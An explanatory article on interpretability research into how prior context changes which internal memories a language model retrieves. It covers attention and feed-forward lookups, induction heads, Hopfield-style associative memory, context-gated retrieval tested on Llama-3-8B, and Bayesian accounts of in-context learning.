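# How prior context changes which internal representations a language model draws on

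## How preceding text shapes what a language model looks up

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text it already has. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it learned, and these stay fixed in ordinary use. The same question can still get different answers. If "What is the symbol for Mercury?" follows a page of chemistry homework, a good model will answer Hg. After a list of planets, the likely answer is ☿, and after a chapter on Roman gods, it may well be the caduceus, the winged staff. The question and the weights are the same each time, so the difference has to come from the context, which is all the text the model has at that moment, including instructions, examples and earlier conversation.

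Researchers disagree about what context does inside a language model. Some think training produces a set of stable representations (patterns in the model's internal numbers that carry information, such as a word's meaning) and context selects among them. Others think context changes the representations themselves. A third, simpler view is that models mostly copy and mix recent text. Deciding between these views requires knowing how an earlier word affects a later lookup, a process with few enough steps to trace by hand.

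### From token to lookup

Almost all current language models are transformers. The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector for "bank" is the same in every sentence. From there each position in the text carries a running vector, the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, every layer reads from this vector and adds its own output back in. The numbers at one position and one layer make up an activation. In a slightly simplified form of the notation in Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, one layer performs two additions:

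x′ = x + (the summed outputs of the attention heads)

x″ = x′ + FF(x′), where FF is the feed-forward layer

Whatever a layer adds to the vector stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

Attention is the only step in a transformer that moves information between token positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It predicts the next token directly from the current token's embedding, so earlier text can't affect its output, and the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack").

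An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head has fixed matrices that turn the running vector at a position into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including i (multiply matching entries, then add). The softmax function turns these scores into weights:

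aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

This leaves out a scaling constant. The weights are positive and sum to one, so a higher score for one position takes weight away from the others. The head then averages the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, passes the result through an output matrix and adds it to the running vector at position i. If the query at "bank" matches the key at "river", information about the river ends up in the vector for "bank". (Recall in a modern Hopfield network, a mathematical model of associative memory, has the same form.)

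The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. In the classic design these layers hold about two-thirds of the weights, according to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who proposed reading them as a memory:

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

The rows of K are keys and the rows of V are values, and training fixes both. The function f is something like ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. So the layer scores x against every key, drops the negative scores, and adds up the remaining keys' values, each weighted by its key's score.

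A transformer performs two kinds of lookup. In attention the keys and values come from the context, while in the feed-forward layers they come from the weights, where stored knowledge sits. Both lookups start from the running vector at the current position, which earlier attention layers have already altered. This altered vector is the effective query, the activation that determines what later heads and layers return. For example, "Mercury" starts with the same embedding after chemistry as after planets, but by the middle layers the two vectors differ and match different keys. *MemoryLLM* (2026), which proposes a more interpretable feed-forward memory, lists this as an obstacle to interpreting ordinary feed-forward layers, because the vectors that address the memories can change considerably with context, so nobody can tie a memory to a particular word.

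### A toy lookup for "bank"

Suppose a memory has two keys, river at (2, 0) and money at (0, 2), and the word "bank" without context gives the query (1, 1). Both keys score 2, so a softmax weights them equally. If earlier text about a muddy path causes an attention head to add (0.6, −0.6) to the query, it becomes (1.6, 0.4), and the scores become 3.2 for river and 0.8 for money.

| Query | River score | Money score | Softmax shares | Coefficients with a threshold of 1 |
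|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), no context | 2 | 2 | 50% / 50% | 1 / 1 |
| (1.6, 0.4), river context | 3.2 | 0.8 | 92% / 8% | 2.2 / 0 |

The bare query is like a vague prompt because it fits both readings equally well. The river context makes it like a grounded prompt by adding a detail that nearly rules out the other reading. A researcher could also add (0.6, −0.6) by hand, without any context; a vector added this way is called a steering vector.

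The softmax column is a convenience, since real feed-forward layers use thresholds, or smoother gated versions of them, and their keys do not compete for a fixed total. The last column subtracts 1 from each score and sets negative results to zero. Money becomes zero there because its own score fell below 1, not because river's rose. With a threshold of zero, both memories would stay active, river at 3.2 and money at 0.8.

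One can describe the same event with the weights moving instead. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that when a feed-forward network follows an attention layer, running it with context on weights W gives exactly the output of running it without context on weights W + ΔW, where

ΔW = (W δ) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here a is the attention output without the context, and δ is what the context adds to it. Multiplying W + ΔW by a gives Wa + Wδ, the result with context, because the factor aᵀa / ‖a‖² equals 1. (With residual connections, the full theorem adds a vector term.) In the toy case, the river key becomes (2.6, 0.6) and the money key becomes (−0.6, 1.4). The bare query (1, 1) scores 3.2 against the river key and 0.8 against the money key, as before. The model never computes ΔW, which is why Dherin and colleagues call it implicit, and each token needs its own ΔW.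 Still, the result means that "context changes the query" and "context changes the memory" can be two ways of writing the same fact, so selecting and rewriting are rival theories only if they differ in some other way.

### What real memories look like

Geva and colleagues tested their interpretation on a 16-layer model with 4,096 memories per layer. They sampled 160 keys, retrieved the 25 stretches of training text that best matched each key, and asked graduate students what the stretches had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, the stretches more often shared a topic, such as television shows, but no wording.

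Geva and colleagues also checked how often a value's top-ranked token was the token that actually followed its key's best example. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, which is far above the 0.0004% expected from a random guess but far below what a table mapping patterns to next words would achieve. A lookup also blends hundreds of partial matches instead of returning a single entry. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it.

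The model in that experiment is old, but the interpretation also applies to newer ones. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) applied it to Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and found the memories about as easy to interpret as the features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool built for that purpose.

*ICA Lens* (2026) traces the word "bank" through GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, in a paragraph that uses the word four times. The method, independent component analysis, finds directions along which activations vary in statistically unusual ways, and human annotators then label the directions. At the embedding, all four occurrences are identical. By layer 10, the strongest labels for the first occurrence, where a woman named Maya stops at the bank before a trip, include Department and Investment. Those for the second,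 where she sits on a grassy bank, include Crouch, Sit and Body Movement. Each occurrence is a mixture of topic, grammar and scene, and there is no single river-versus-money direction like the one in the toy example. At layer 8, Financial is still the third-strongest label for the grassy bank, behind Water.

The fourth "bank" appears in the phrase "a bank of earth holding the river in place", which the text contrasts with a bank that has counters and vaults. Any human reader takes this "bank" for a riverside, but its activation still carries the labels Financial and Investment. The words "of earth" come later, and attention in these models reaches only backwards, so the effective query at a token reflects only what came before it. The labels are working hypotheses and this is one paragraph in one small model, but the point about order follows from the architecture.

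In many recent models, context also affects which memories are used. A mixture-of-experts model divides its feed-forward layers into blocks called experts and runs only a few for each token. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) describes this as the dominant design for frontier models and notes that the choice of experts depends entirely on the current activation, multiplied by a fixed routing matrix. In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) compared about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, used in the same sense in some pairs and in different senses in others. In DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models, the chosen experts overlapped less when the senses differed. The gap was wider in the middle layers and grew with model size. However, DeepSeek-R1 also has 256 experts per layer, compared with Mixtral's 8, so size may not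 be the cause.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports a more striking result than Olson and colleagues do, but the evidence is much weaker. The experts its model chooses for the word "bank" differ by 86% between "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The model picks four experts at each step, so an 86% difference means that the two phrases share one of the seven distinct experts chosen. The result comes from one pair of phrases, in a purpose-built model with fewer than 85 million parameters.

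### Other ways for context to change an answer

When a prompt mentions chemistry homework, the context changes the query so that the model retrieves the symbol Hg, which is already stored in its weights. But if the prompt says "In this game, the symbol for Mercury is a blue triangle", the weights don't contain that fact, so attention has to copy "blue triangle" from the prompt to the answer.

Context might also change what an activation pattern means. Suppose a prompt sets up a code in which planets stand for days of the week. A pattern that represents "small planet near the Sun" in other contexts might then represent "Wednesday" to the layers that use it. Researchers disagree about whether models reorganise their representations in this way or only appear to, and most of the debate concerns an artificial task with words on a graph.

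Each possibility calls for a different test. If context only changed the query, damaging the stored fact should disrupt the answer. If the model copied from the prompt, blocking attention to "blue triangle" should disrupt the answer, and the stored fact should hardly matter. If the meaning of the pattern changed, a classifier trained on ordinary text should misclassify it. In practice, one prompt can involve all three, which is a large part of why the evidence is hard to interpret.

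### The induction circuit

Researchers understand one copying mechanism in detail. If a text mentions "Maya Okafor" and later repeats "Maya", two attention heads in different layers produce "Okafor". For simplicity, this example treats each name as one token.

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" at the position of "Okafor" attends one step back and adds a copy of "Maya" to the running vector there.
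2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from the running vectors. The key at "Okafor" now contains the information "the token before this was Maya".
3. At the second "Maya", the induction head's query encodes the current token. It matches the key at "Okafor", and the softmax puts most of the weight on that position.
4. The head copies the value from "Okafor" to the current position, which raises the score of "Okafor" as the next token.

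Elhage and colleagues explain that the induction circuit works because the key comes from tokens shifted one place back. Here context changes the key rather than the query. That cannot happen in a feed-forward lookup, because its keys are fixed weights. The circuit needs two layers because the second head depends on the first head's output, so one-layer models do not form it.

Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that word statistics learned in training could not help. The heads still attended to the right places. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this test to define an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the attended token's score.

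Olsson and colleagues went further and proposed that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, meaning changes in behaviour that come from examples or information in the context, with no change to the weights. They measured this by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Across 34 models, this ability appeared abruptly early in training, at the same time as the induction heads. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but "medium" and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

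How far this supports the copying view depends on what counts as copying. Olsson and colleagues found heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. For example, a head can match a word to its earlier translation in another language, then promote the translation of whatever followed that earlier word. Such a head follows the induction rule, but it can do so only because the representations it compares already encode meaning.

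### The database analogy

In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (October 2023), the AI researcher François Chollet compares a language model to a database and a prompt to a search query. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, he treats "rewrite this in the style of" as a "program key" that points to a stored transformation, with the poem and "Shakespeare" as its inputs. Unlike a real database, he says, the model stores programs as well as facts, and its store is continuous. A slightly different prompt therefore retrieves a slightly different program, and points between stored items also return something, whether or not it is accurate.

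Chollet says this is only a mental model, and the mechanisms described above show where it fails. All tokens pass through the same layers of a transformer, and nothing marks some as the key and others as the input. The model also builds a new query at every position and every layer, rather than submitting just one. The induction circuit returns a record that the search itself contained, which an ordinary database does not do. The analogy does hold in one respect, which is that a fixed store gives different results for different vectors and similar results for similar ones. Chollet also claims that thousands of rewordings would each give a slightly different program, but this is a prediction about behaviour, and the post reports no measurements of it.

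### Reading activations and testing them

Most of the evidence about context comes from a handful of methods, some of which read activations and some of which interfere with them.

A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one recognisable property or concept. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. The Financial direction in GPT-2 Small may be one such feature.

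A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. To build one for "bank", a researcher would collect activations from many sentences, label each as river or money, and train the probe to tell the two apart. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the activations contain information about the word's meaning in an accessible form.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, often with tens of thousands of entries. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many features at once. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) reports that such features get better at separating the senses of an ambiguous word from around the sixth layer, and that the attention output separates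 them better than other parts of the layer do.

None of this shows that the model uses the information a researcher can read from it. Ye and colleagues report that classifiers using a few sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B reached an accuracy of 0.846 on a standard test, while the same test on a transformer with random weights gave 0.798. A random network still passes along a scrambled version of its input, which the classifier can learn to unscramble. A classifier's accuracy therefore means little without such a baseline, and even accuracy well above the baseline shows only that the information is present.

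Researchers find out what a model uses by intervening on its internals. In ablation, they switch off a component to see what depends on it. In activation patching, they replace an activation in one run with the activation from another. For example, they might save the vector at "bank" from a sentence about a river, insert it into a sentence about money, and check whether the continuation shifts toward water. If it does, the inserted vector caused that shift.

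Interventions can also mislead about what a head does. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous word to its clue, as from "lamb" to "marinated" or "friendly". In a model with 14 million parameters, they found one that gave the clue 76% of its attention on average. When they changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of", which showed that it had mostly been attending to whatever word came immediately before. Even so, disabling this head and a neighbour removed about 21 percentage points more of the model's disambiguation score than disabling other heads in the same layer.

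In a model with 410 million parameters, Rivière and Trott found heads that passed the "sort of" test and kept attending to the clue when it was a different part of speech. These looked like much better candidates. Disabling six of the best reduced performance by less than one percentage point on average, and had no measurable effect at the layer that separated the senses best. The larger model has 384 heads, 16 times as many as the smaller one, and several of them may carry the same clue. If so, the small effect shows that the model can work without those six heads, but not whether it relies on them when they are enabled.

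## Theory: retrieval from an associative memory

The toy lookup for "bank" is a small associative memory, a store that returns an item when given something similar to it. The mathematics of such memories is decades older than language models, and it describes when a query returns a single item or a mixture. A recent extension adds context as a separate input.

### Hopfield's network

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) illustrates associative memory with a stored journal reference, "H. A. Kramers & G. H. Wannier Phys. Rev. 60, 252 (1941)". The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" might be enough to retrieve the whole entry, and an ideal memory would retrieve it even with the misspelling "Vannier".

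Hopfield's network has N units, each either on (1) or off (0), so a memory is a pattern of N ones and zeros. The connection Tᵢⱼ between two units gains 1 for every stored memory in which they agree and loses 1 for every memory in which they differ. To recall something, a user sets the units to a partial or damaged pattern and lets them update one at a time in random order. A unit turns on if its connections from the active units add up to more than zero, and off if they add up to less. Each state has an energy:

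E = −½ Σ Tᵢⱼ Vᵢ Vⱼ

Here Vᵢ is the state of unit i. No update can raise E, so the network settles at a local minimum. Storing a memory creates a local minimum at that pattern.

Stored memories interfere with each other when there are too many. With 100 units and 5 memories, Hopfield found that recall was almost always exact. With 15 memories, only about half stayed within five errors of the original, and the rest ended up far from it. He put the limit at about 0.15N memories for a network of N units.

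Hopfield also considered ambiguous queries. In the linear networks of the time, an input made of 60% of one cue and 40% of another produced a 60/40 mixture of the two outputs, which is usually meaningless. Hopfield's network would most likely settle on the first memory. Attention in a transformer can either mix memories or settle on one, and later work on increasing the number of memories a network can store explains why.

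### From energy to attention

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, traced the low capacity to an energy that falls too slowly as the state approaches a memory. The classical energy in effect adds up the squared overlaps between the state and each memory. Take 100 units with values of +1 or −1. A state identical to one memory has an overlap of 100 with that memory and typically an overlap of about +10 or −10 with an unrelated one. The squares are 10,000 and 100, so a hundred unrelated memories together contribute as much as the right one. If the energy used fourth powers instead, it would take ten thousand unrelated memories to contribute as much.

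Steeper functions therefore let the network store more memories. Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues used an exponential function in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (2017) and proved that capacity then grows exponentially with the number of units.

These networks still had on/off units. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential version to vectors of ordinary numbers. For stored patterns xᵢ and a query ξ, their energy is

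E = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ · ξ) + ½ ξ · ξ + constant

The first term is low when the query matches a stored pattern, and the second keeps the query from growing without limit. The number β controls how sharply the memory distinguishes better matches from worse ones. The rule that lowers this energy is

new ξ = Σᵢ pᵢ xᵢ, with p = softmax(β xᵢ · ξ)

This is the attention formula, with β as the scaling constant and the stored patterns as both keys and values. To turn it into a transformer's attention head, Ramsauer and colleagues use the head's key and query matrices to produce the patterns and the query, set β to 1/√d, where d is the length of a key, and apply a value matrix to the result.

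The match is only partial, because a Hopfield network repeats its update with the same memories until its state stops changing, while a transformer layer updates once and passes the result to a layer with different matrices. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one update is enough to retrieve a pattern when the patterns are far enough apart, so this difference may not matter much when the query clearly matches one of them.

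A second limit is that nothing guarantees that a layer in a standard model moves downhill on the energy. Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, showed that attention is exactly one downhill step on an energy of this type if the key matrix equals the value matrix and the query matrix equals the output matrix. Ordinary transformers learn all four separately. Rotary position encodings, which many current models use to represent word order, further complicate this equivalence. Xu and colleagues trained models with the matrices tied in this way, and these could match ordinary ones at a scale of hundreds of millions of parameters.

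### Blends and single memories

How far a pattern stands apart from the others decides whether a query can retrieve it alone. Ramsauer and colleagues define the separation of pattern i as

Δᵢ = xᵢ · xᵢ − max xᵢ · xⱼ (over all other patterns j)

For a query close enough to the pattern, the retrieval error shrinks exponentially as Δᵢ grows. If no pattern stands apart from the others, the weights are almost equal and the network returns roughly the average of all stored patterns. In the intermediate case, some patterns resemble each other but differ from the rest. For a query near such a group, the network returns the group's average, which Ramsauer and colleagues call a metastable state.

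The "bank" example shows the two extremes. Let river (2, 0) and money (0, 2) be the stored patterns, with β = 1. The bare query (1, 1) scores the same against both, so the update returns their average, which is (1, 1) again. Repeating the update changes nothing, but this balance is unstable, and a small shift toward either pattern grows with each update. After the muddy path shifts the query to (1.6, 0.4), one update gives (1.83, 0.17), the next gives (1.93, 0.07), and the state settles near (1.96, 0.04), where money has about 2% of the weight. The energy falls from 0.77 at the shifted query to 0.67 at the final state, compared with 1.00 at (1, 1).

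With β = 0.4, the same clue fails to settle the meaning. The query (1.6, 0.4) moves to (1.45, 0.55), then to (1.34, 0.66), and eventually returns to the blend at (1, 1). The effect of a detail in a prompt therefore depends on the sharpness of the lookup as well as on the detail itself. A transformer fixes β, but longer query and key vectors increase the scores just as a larger β would, so training can make some heads sharper than others.

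For each attention head in BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions, Ramsauer and colleagues found the smallest number of tokens that together received 90% of the head's attention. For many heads in the lower layers, this was more than half of the text. In the middle layers, it was often either between an eighth and a half of the text or less than a thirty-second. For most heads in the last layers, it was between a thirty-second and an eighth, or 16 to 64 tokens in a 512-token text. BERT's attention heads therefore rarely retrieve a single item, and Geva and colleagues found much the same for feed-forward memories.

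### A gate for context

In a Hopfield network the query is the only input, so any effect of context has to be in the query already. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, give context an input of its own. Each memory has a gate, a number that the context sets, and the memory's score becomes

score = (similarity to the query) + λ × (gate)

A softmax with sharpness β turns these scores into retrieval probabilities, and λ sets how much context counts. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, adding λ × gate to a memory's score multiplies its weight by exp(βλ × gate), just as a prior probability multiplies the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

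The full model has two more parts. The gates of similar memories suppress each other with strength α, and the retrieval probabilities feed back into the gates. When the system comes to rest, the vector of scores is

r = b + λA⁻¹u + λ²A⁻¹p

where b holds the query similarities, u is the push that context gives each gate, and p holds the retrieval probabilities. The matrix A describes the suppression and has no effect when α is zero. Choraria and colleagues proved that there is only one such resting state if λ is small enough. They also proved that above a critical α a single gate takes over, even when the context favours no memory in particular.

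The stored memories stay the same throughout, so the model is a formal version of the selection view of what context does. It also shows how strongly context has to favour a memory for selection to work.

### How large a gap is enough

Let Δ_raw be the target memory's similarity to the query minus that of its closest rival, and let Δ_gate be the target's gate minus the highest gate of any rival. With N memories, the separation theorem of Choraria and colleagues guarantees the target a probability of at least 1 − ε if

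Δ_raw + λΔ_gate ≥ (1/β) ln((1 − ε)(N − 1)/ε)

The proof is short. If every rival trails the target by at least Δ, each one's softmax weight is at most e^(−βΔ) times the target's. There are N − 1 rivals, so

P(target) ≥ 1 / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−βΔ))

Requiring the right-hand side to be at least 1 − ε and solving for Δ gives the theorem.

For example, take 101 memories, β = 2 and ε = 0.1, which asks for a probability of at least 90%. The threshold is ½ ln 900, or about 3.40. If the raw gap is 2.0, the query alone falls short, and context makes the difference:

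| Context | Gate contribution λΔ_gate | Total gap | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 | 35% |
| Helpful | +1.5 | 3.5 | 92% |
| Misleading | −1.5 | 0.5 | 3% |

These are worst-case figures because they assume that all 100 rivals trail the target by exactly the total gap. If only one rival were that close and the rest were far behind, a gap of 2.0 would give the target about 98%. One way to understand a vague prompt is that it leaves many candidates close behind the best one. A specific detail can help by pushing those candidates further back, even if it doesn't move the closest rival.

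The threshold rises slowly with the number of memories. With the same β and ε, the required gap is 1.10 for two candidates and 6.98 for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3's.

A misleading context makes the gate term negative. Suppose someone asks for the astronomical symbol for Mercury in the middle of chemistry homework. The question favours ☿, but the homework opens the gate for Hg. If the raw gap is 2.0 and the gate contributes −2.5, with Hg as the closest rival on both counts, Hg leads by 0.5 and the probability of ☿ can't exceed 27%. The stored symbol for the planet is intact, but the model is unlikely to retrieve it. (When the rival closest to the query and the rival with the highest gate are different memories, the sum understates the target's real lead, so a negative total does not always mean a wrong answer.)

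Choraria and colleagues also simulated the model with 50 random memories in 10 dimensions. Increasing λ never reduced accuracy, and it helped most when the query was moderately noisy. However, the context was a copy of the target memory with noise of 0.3 per dimension, while the noise in the query went up to 3, so increasing λ was bound to help because it gave more weight to a cleaner copy of the target.

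### The test on Llama-3-8B

Applying the theory to a real language model requires deciding what counts as a memory. Choraria and colleagues chose the rows of the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for each token. Each row belongs to one token in the vocabulary, and the token's score is the dot product of its row with the activation, as in the theory. The researchers tested the idea on Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, using in-context learning, where the prompt includes a few solved examples before each question.

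They first applied the unembedding matrix to the unmodified model's activations at every layer, to see how many tokens shared the probability. Without examples, the probability stayed spread over many tokens. With examples, it concentrated on the possible labels in the later layers, and the effective number of active memories fell sharply. In the theorem's terms, the model then has to choose among a few words instead of the whole vocabulary, so a much smaller gap is enough. But any prompt that makes the next word predictable will concentrate the probability by the last layer, so this result alone doesn't show that a gate caused the drop.

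The second experiment tested the additive formula on SST-2, a task that involves labeling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For each review, Choraria and colleagues recorded the activation with and without the examples in the prompt, and subtracted the second from the first. They averaged these differences over many reviews to get a single context vector, a procedure they took from earlier work on function vectors. Then they added λ times this vector to the activation from a prompt without examples and read off the scores. The best accuracy they found in a search over layers and values of λ was about 86%, compared with about 95% when the examples were in the prompt.

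The context vector is the same for every review, so adding it changes the score for "positive" by one fixed amount and the score for "negative" by another, whether or not the review is favourable. The vector can only raise the labels above the rest of the vocabulary and adjust the balance between them, so the activation without examples must already separate good reviews from bad ones to a large extent. This is good evidence for one part of the selection view, that the examples mostly brought out a distinction the model could already make.

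It is weaker evidence against copying, because the examples in the prompt contain the label words, and a vector that only made recently seen labels more likely would have much the same effect.

Accuracy was much lower on two tasks with more labels, AG-News (four news topics) and TREC (six types of question). Choraria and colleagues attribute this to the larger label sets and to the model's lower accuracy on these tasks even with the examples in place. On all three tasks, context vectors from layer 20 onwards worked best.

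According to the theory, context first narrows the options, and the query then determines which one is retrieved. As evidence, Choraria and colleagues report that a probe could separate the classes by the early to middle layers, while the activations lined up with the label rows only in the final layers. They interpret the early stage as context processing. But the query is the review being classified, so a probe that separates positive from negative reviews must also be using information from the query.

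The last experiment used factual prompts such as "the capital of France is". Choraria and colleagues built one context vector from examples with correct answers and another from examples with deliberately wrong ones, then added each to the same query activation. The vector from correct examples sharpened retrieval of the right answer, while the other moved probability toward competing answers. This second effect is the theorem's negative gate in a real model, although the experiment doesn't show what the vector encoded. It might have encoded something like "answer incorrectly", or just made the kinds of words that appeared in the wrong examples more likely.

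### What the test leaves out

Much of what is new in the theory is missing from the test. Choraria and colleagues set α to zero, which removes the competition between gates, because the rows of a real unembedding matrix are so unevenly arranged that the stable range of α almost vanishes. They dropped the feedback term because a transformer layer does not loop back on itself. They also skipped the learned matrix that would translate context into gates, and used the dot product of the context vector with each row instead. The score of a token with row ζ is then

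ζ · q + λ ζ · c = ζ · (q + λc)

So in this test, setting a gate is the same operation as shifting the query, much like adding a steering vector. In the full theory the two can differ, because gates can favour any combination of memories, and when there are more memories than dimensions, no single shift of the query can produce some of those combinations. The test used only gates that amount to a shift, so it supports the idea that context moves the effective query, but it isn't evidence either way on whether models have anything like a separate gate.

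Treating tokens as memories is a bigger simplification. The row for "Paris" helps the model output the word, but it does not contain the fact that Paris is the capital of France. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in AI models, describes research that looks for associative memories elsewhere. One study of a small two-layer transformer located them in the output matrix of the attention block, and some methods for editing facts assume that the middle feed-forward layers store them. The Llama test measures how a model chooses its output word, which happens after most of the retrieval from those places. It also covers only single-token answers, and Choraria and colleagues leave longer answers and instructions such as "act as a liar" to future work.

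### Energy and misleading context

If context changes the energy landscape, a misleading context may have a measurable effect on the energy. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in Dutch texts that produce a coherence illusion, where an incoherent story seems acceptable because of a word mentioned earlier. In one story, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple. The next morning, she "again" eats an apple. The word "again" is wrong because she has not eaten an apple before, but human readers have less trouble with it than when the earlier text mentions only pears.

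Language models show the same pattern. Takmaz and colleagues measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word. The surprisal of "apple" was lower in all ten models they tested when the story had mentioned the uneaten apple. In the gate model's terms, the mention raised the score of a wrong continuation, though simple copying would also raise it.

Surprisal describes only the output, so Takmaz and colleagues also measured attention entropy, how widely a head spreads its attention over earlier words. A head that attends to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its attention equally among eight has 3 bits. In a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2, the heads whose entropy changed most when the uneaten apple was present were mostly in the later half of the layers. Some of these heads spread their attention more widely and others less. Takmaz and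 colleagues point out that wide attention need not mean confusion, because the relevant information may be in several places.

They then switched off the 25 heads with the largest changes. Surprisal stayed the same for the story that mentioned only pears, but changed for the stories that mentioned an apple, including the one in which Megan had eaten an apple. The heads therefore seem to help the model use earlier mentions, whether or not those mentions justify "again". The same pattern appeared in a second set of stories with "again", but in stories with "too", switching off the same heads changed surprisal in all conditions.

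Takmaz and colleagues computed the energy by putting the queries and keys of two Dutch GPT-2 models into the formula from Ramsauer and colleagues. They expected low energy when the query had one very good match in the text and high energy when attention was diffuse. But the most coherent story, in which Megan ate one apple and declined another, had the highest energy both at "again", especially in the later layers, and at "apple". At "apple", the story with no earlier apple generally had the lowest energy.

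Takmaz and colleagues suggest that the energy was high because the query matched several keys at once. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because extra matches increase the sum inside the formula's logarithm and so lower the energy. In the toy memory with β = 1, a query at (2, 0) has about 0.67 lower energy when both stored patterns are (2, 0) than when the second is (0, 2).

The other terms of the formula are a more likely source. They depend on the length of the query vector, the length of the longest key and the number of keys. In Hopfield theory, the stored patterns are the same for every query, so the last two are constants and drop out of any comparison. In a transformer, each story has its own keys, so the energies of two stories come from different energy functions. A difference between them shows that the model's queries or keys changed with the context, but a lower energy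 does not mean that the text is more coherent.

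## Context as evidence, and how it compares with steering

Associative memory describes a single lookup, but not how much a given piece of context should change an answer. Many researchers use probability theory for that. They treat the text so far as evidence about what kind of text it is, and the next word as a prediction based on that evidence.

### Inferring the kind of text

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, started from the fact that ordinary documents stay coherent over long stretches. A short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model predicts the text better if it can infer that the text is a biography. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property of a document its latent concept. They argued that in-context learning uses the same ability to infer a latent concept. After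 "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish", although it was not explicitly trained to learn from examples.

For a context x, an answer y and a concept c, the account has two formulas:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c) · p(c | x), summed over all concepts

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c)

The first equation averages the predictions under each concept, weighted by the concept's probability given the context. The second is Bayes' rule. The prior p(c) reflects how common the concept was in training, and the likelihood p(x | c) measures how well the concept predicts the text in the prompt.

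The question about the symbol for Mercury could fit chemistry and astronomy equally well. If the prior is 60% for chemistry and 40% for astronomy, and the answer is Hg 95% of the time in chemistry and 5% of the time in astronomy, then the probability of Hg is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%. If the question follows a page of homework that is 20 times as likely under chemistry, the odds for chemistry rise from 1.5 to 1 to 30 to 1, and the probability of Hg rises to 92%.

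A vague prompt is about equally likely under many concepts, so the likelihoods cancel out and the prior determines the answer. A grounded prompt contains details that would be very improbable under most concepts, so the prior matters much less.

Xie and colleagues proved that examples can single out one concept. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is the ratio of their prior probabilities times exp(n · r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r stays below zero, this relative weight shrinks exponentially as examples are added. The proof is hard because prompts don't look like training text. A biography, for example, almost never jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The right concept still gets the most weight if each example provides more information about it than the jump removes.

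The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, that a simple kind of random process (a hidden Markov model) generated each document, and that the prompt's concept occurred in training. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text of this kind, and in-context learning appeared in both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network. The account therefore describes what a model computes but explains little about how attention heads or feed-forward layers would compute it. It is a clear statement of the selection view, since the concepts are fixed and only their probabilities change.

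### How steering vectors are made

Steering changes behaviour without touching the prompt. The survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes two common recipes. Activation Addition runs a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one activation from the other. Contrastive Activation Addition averages such differences over many examples:

d = (mean activation on texts with the behaviour) − (mean activation on texts without it)

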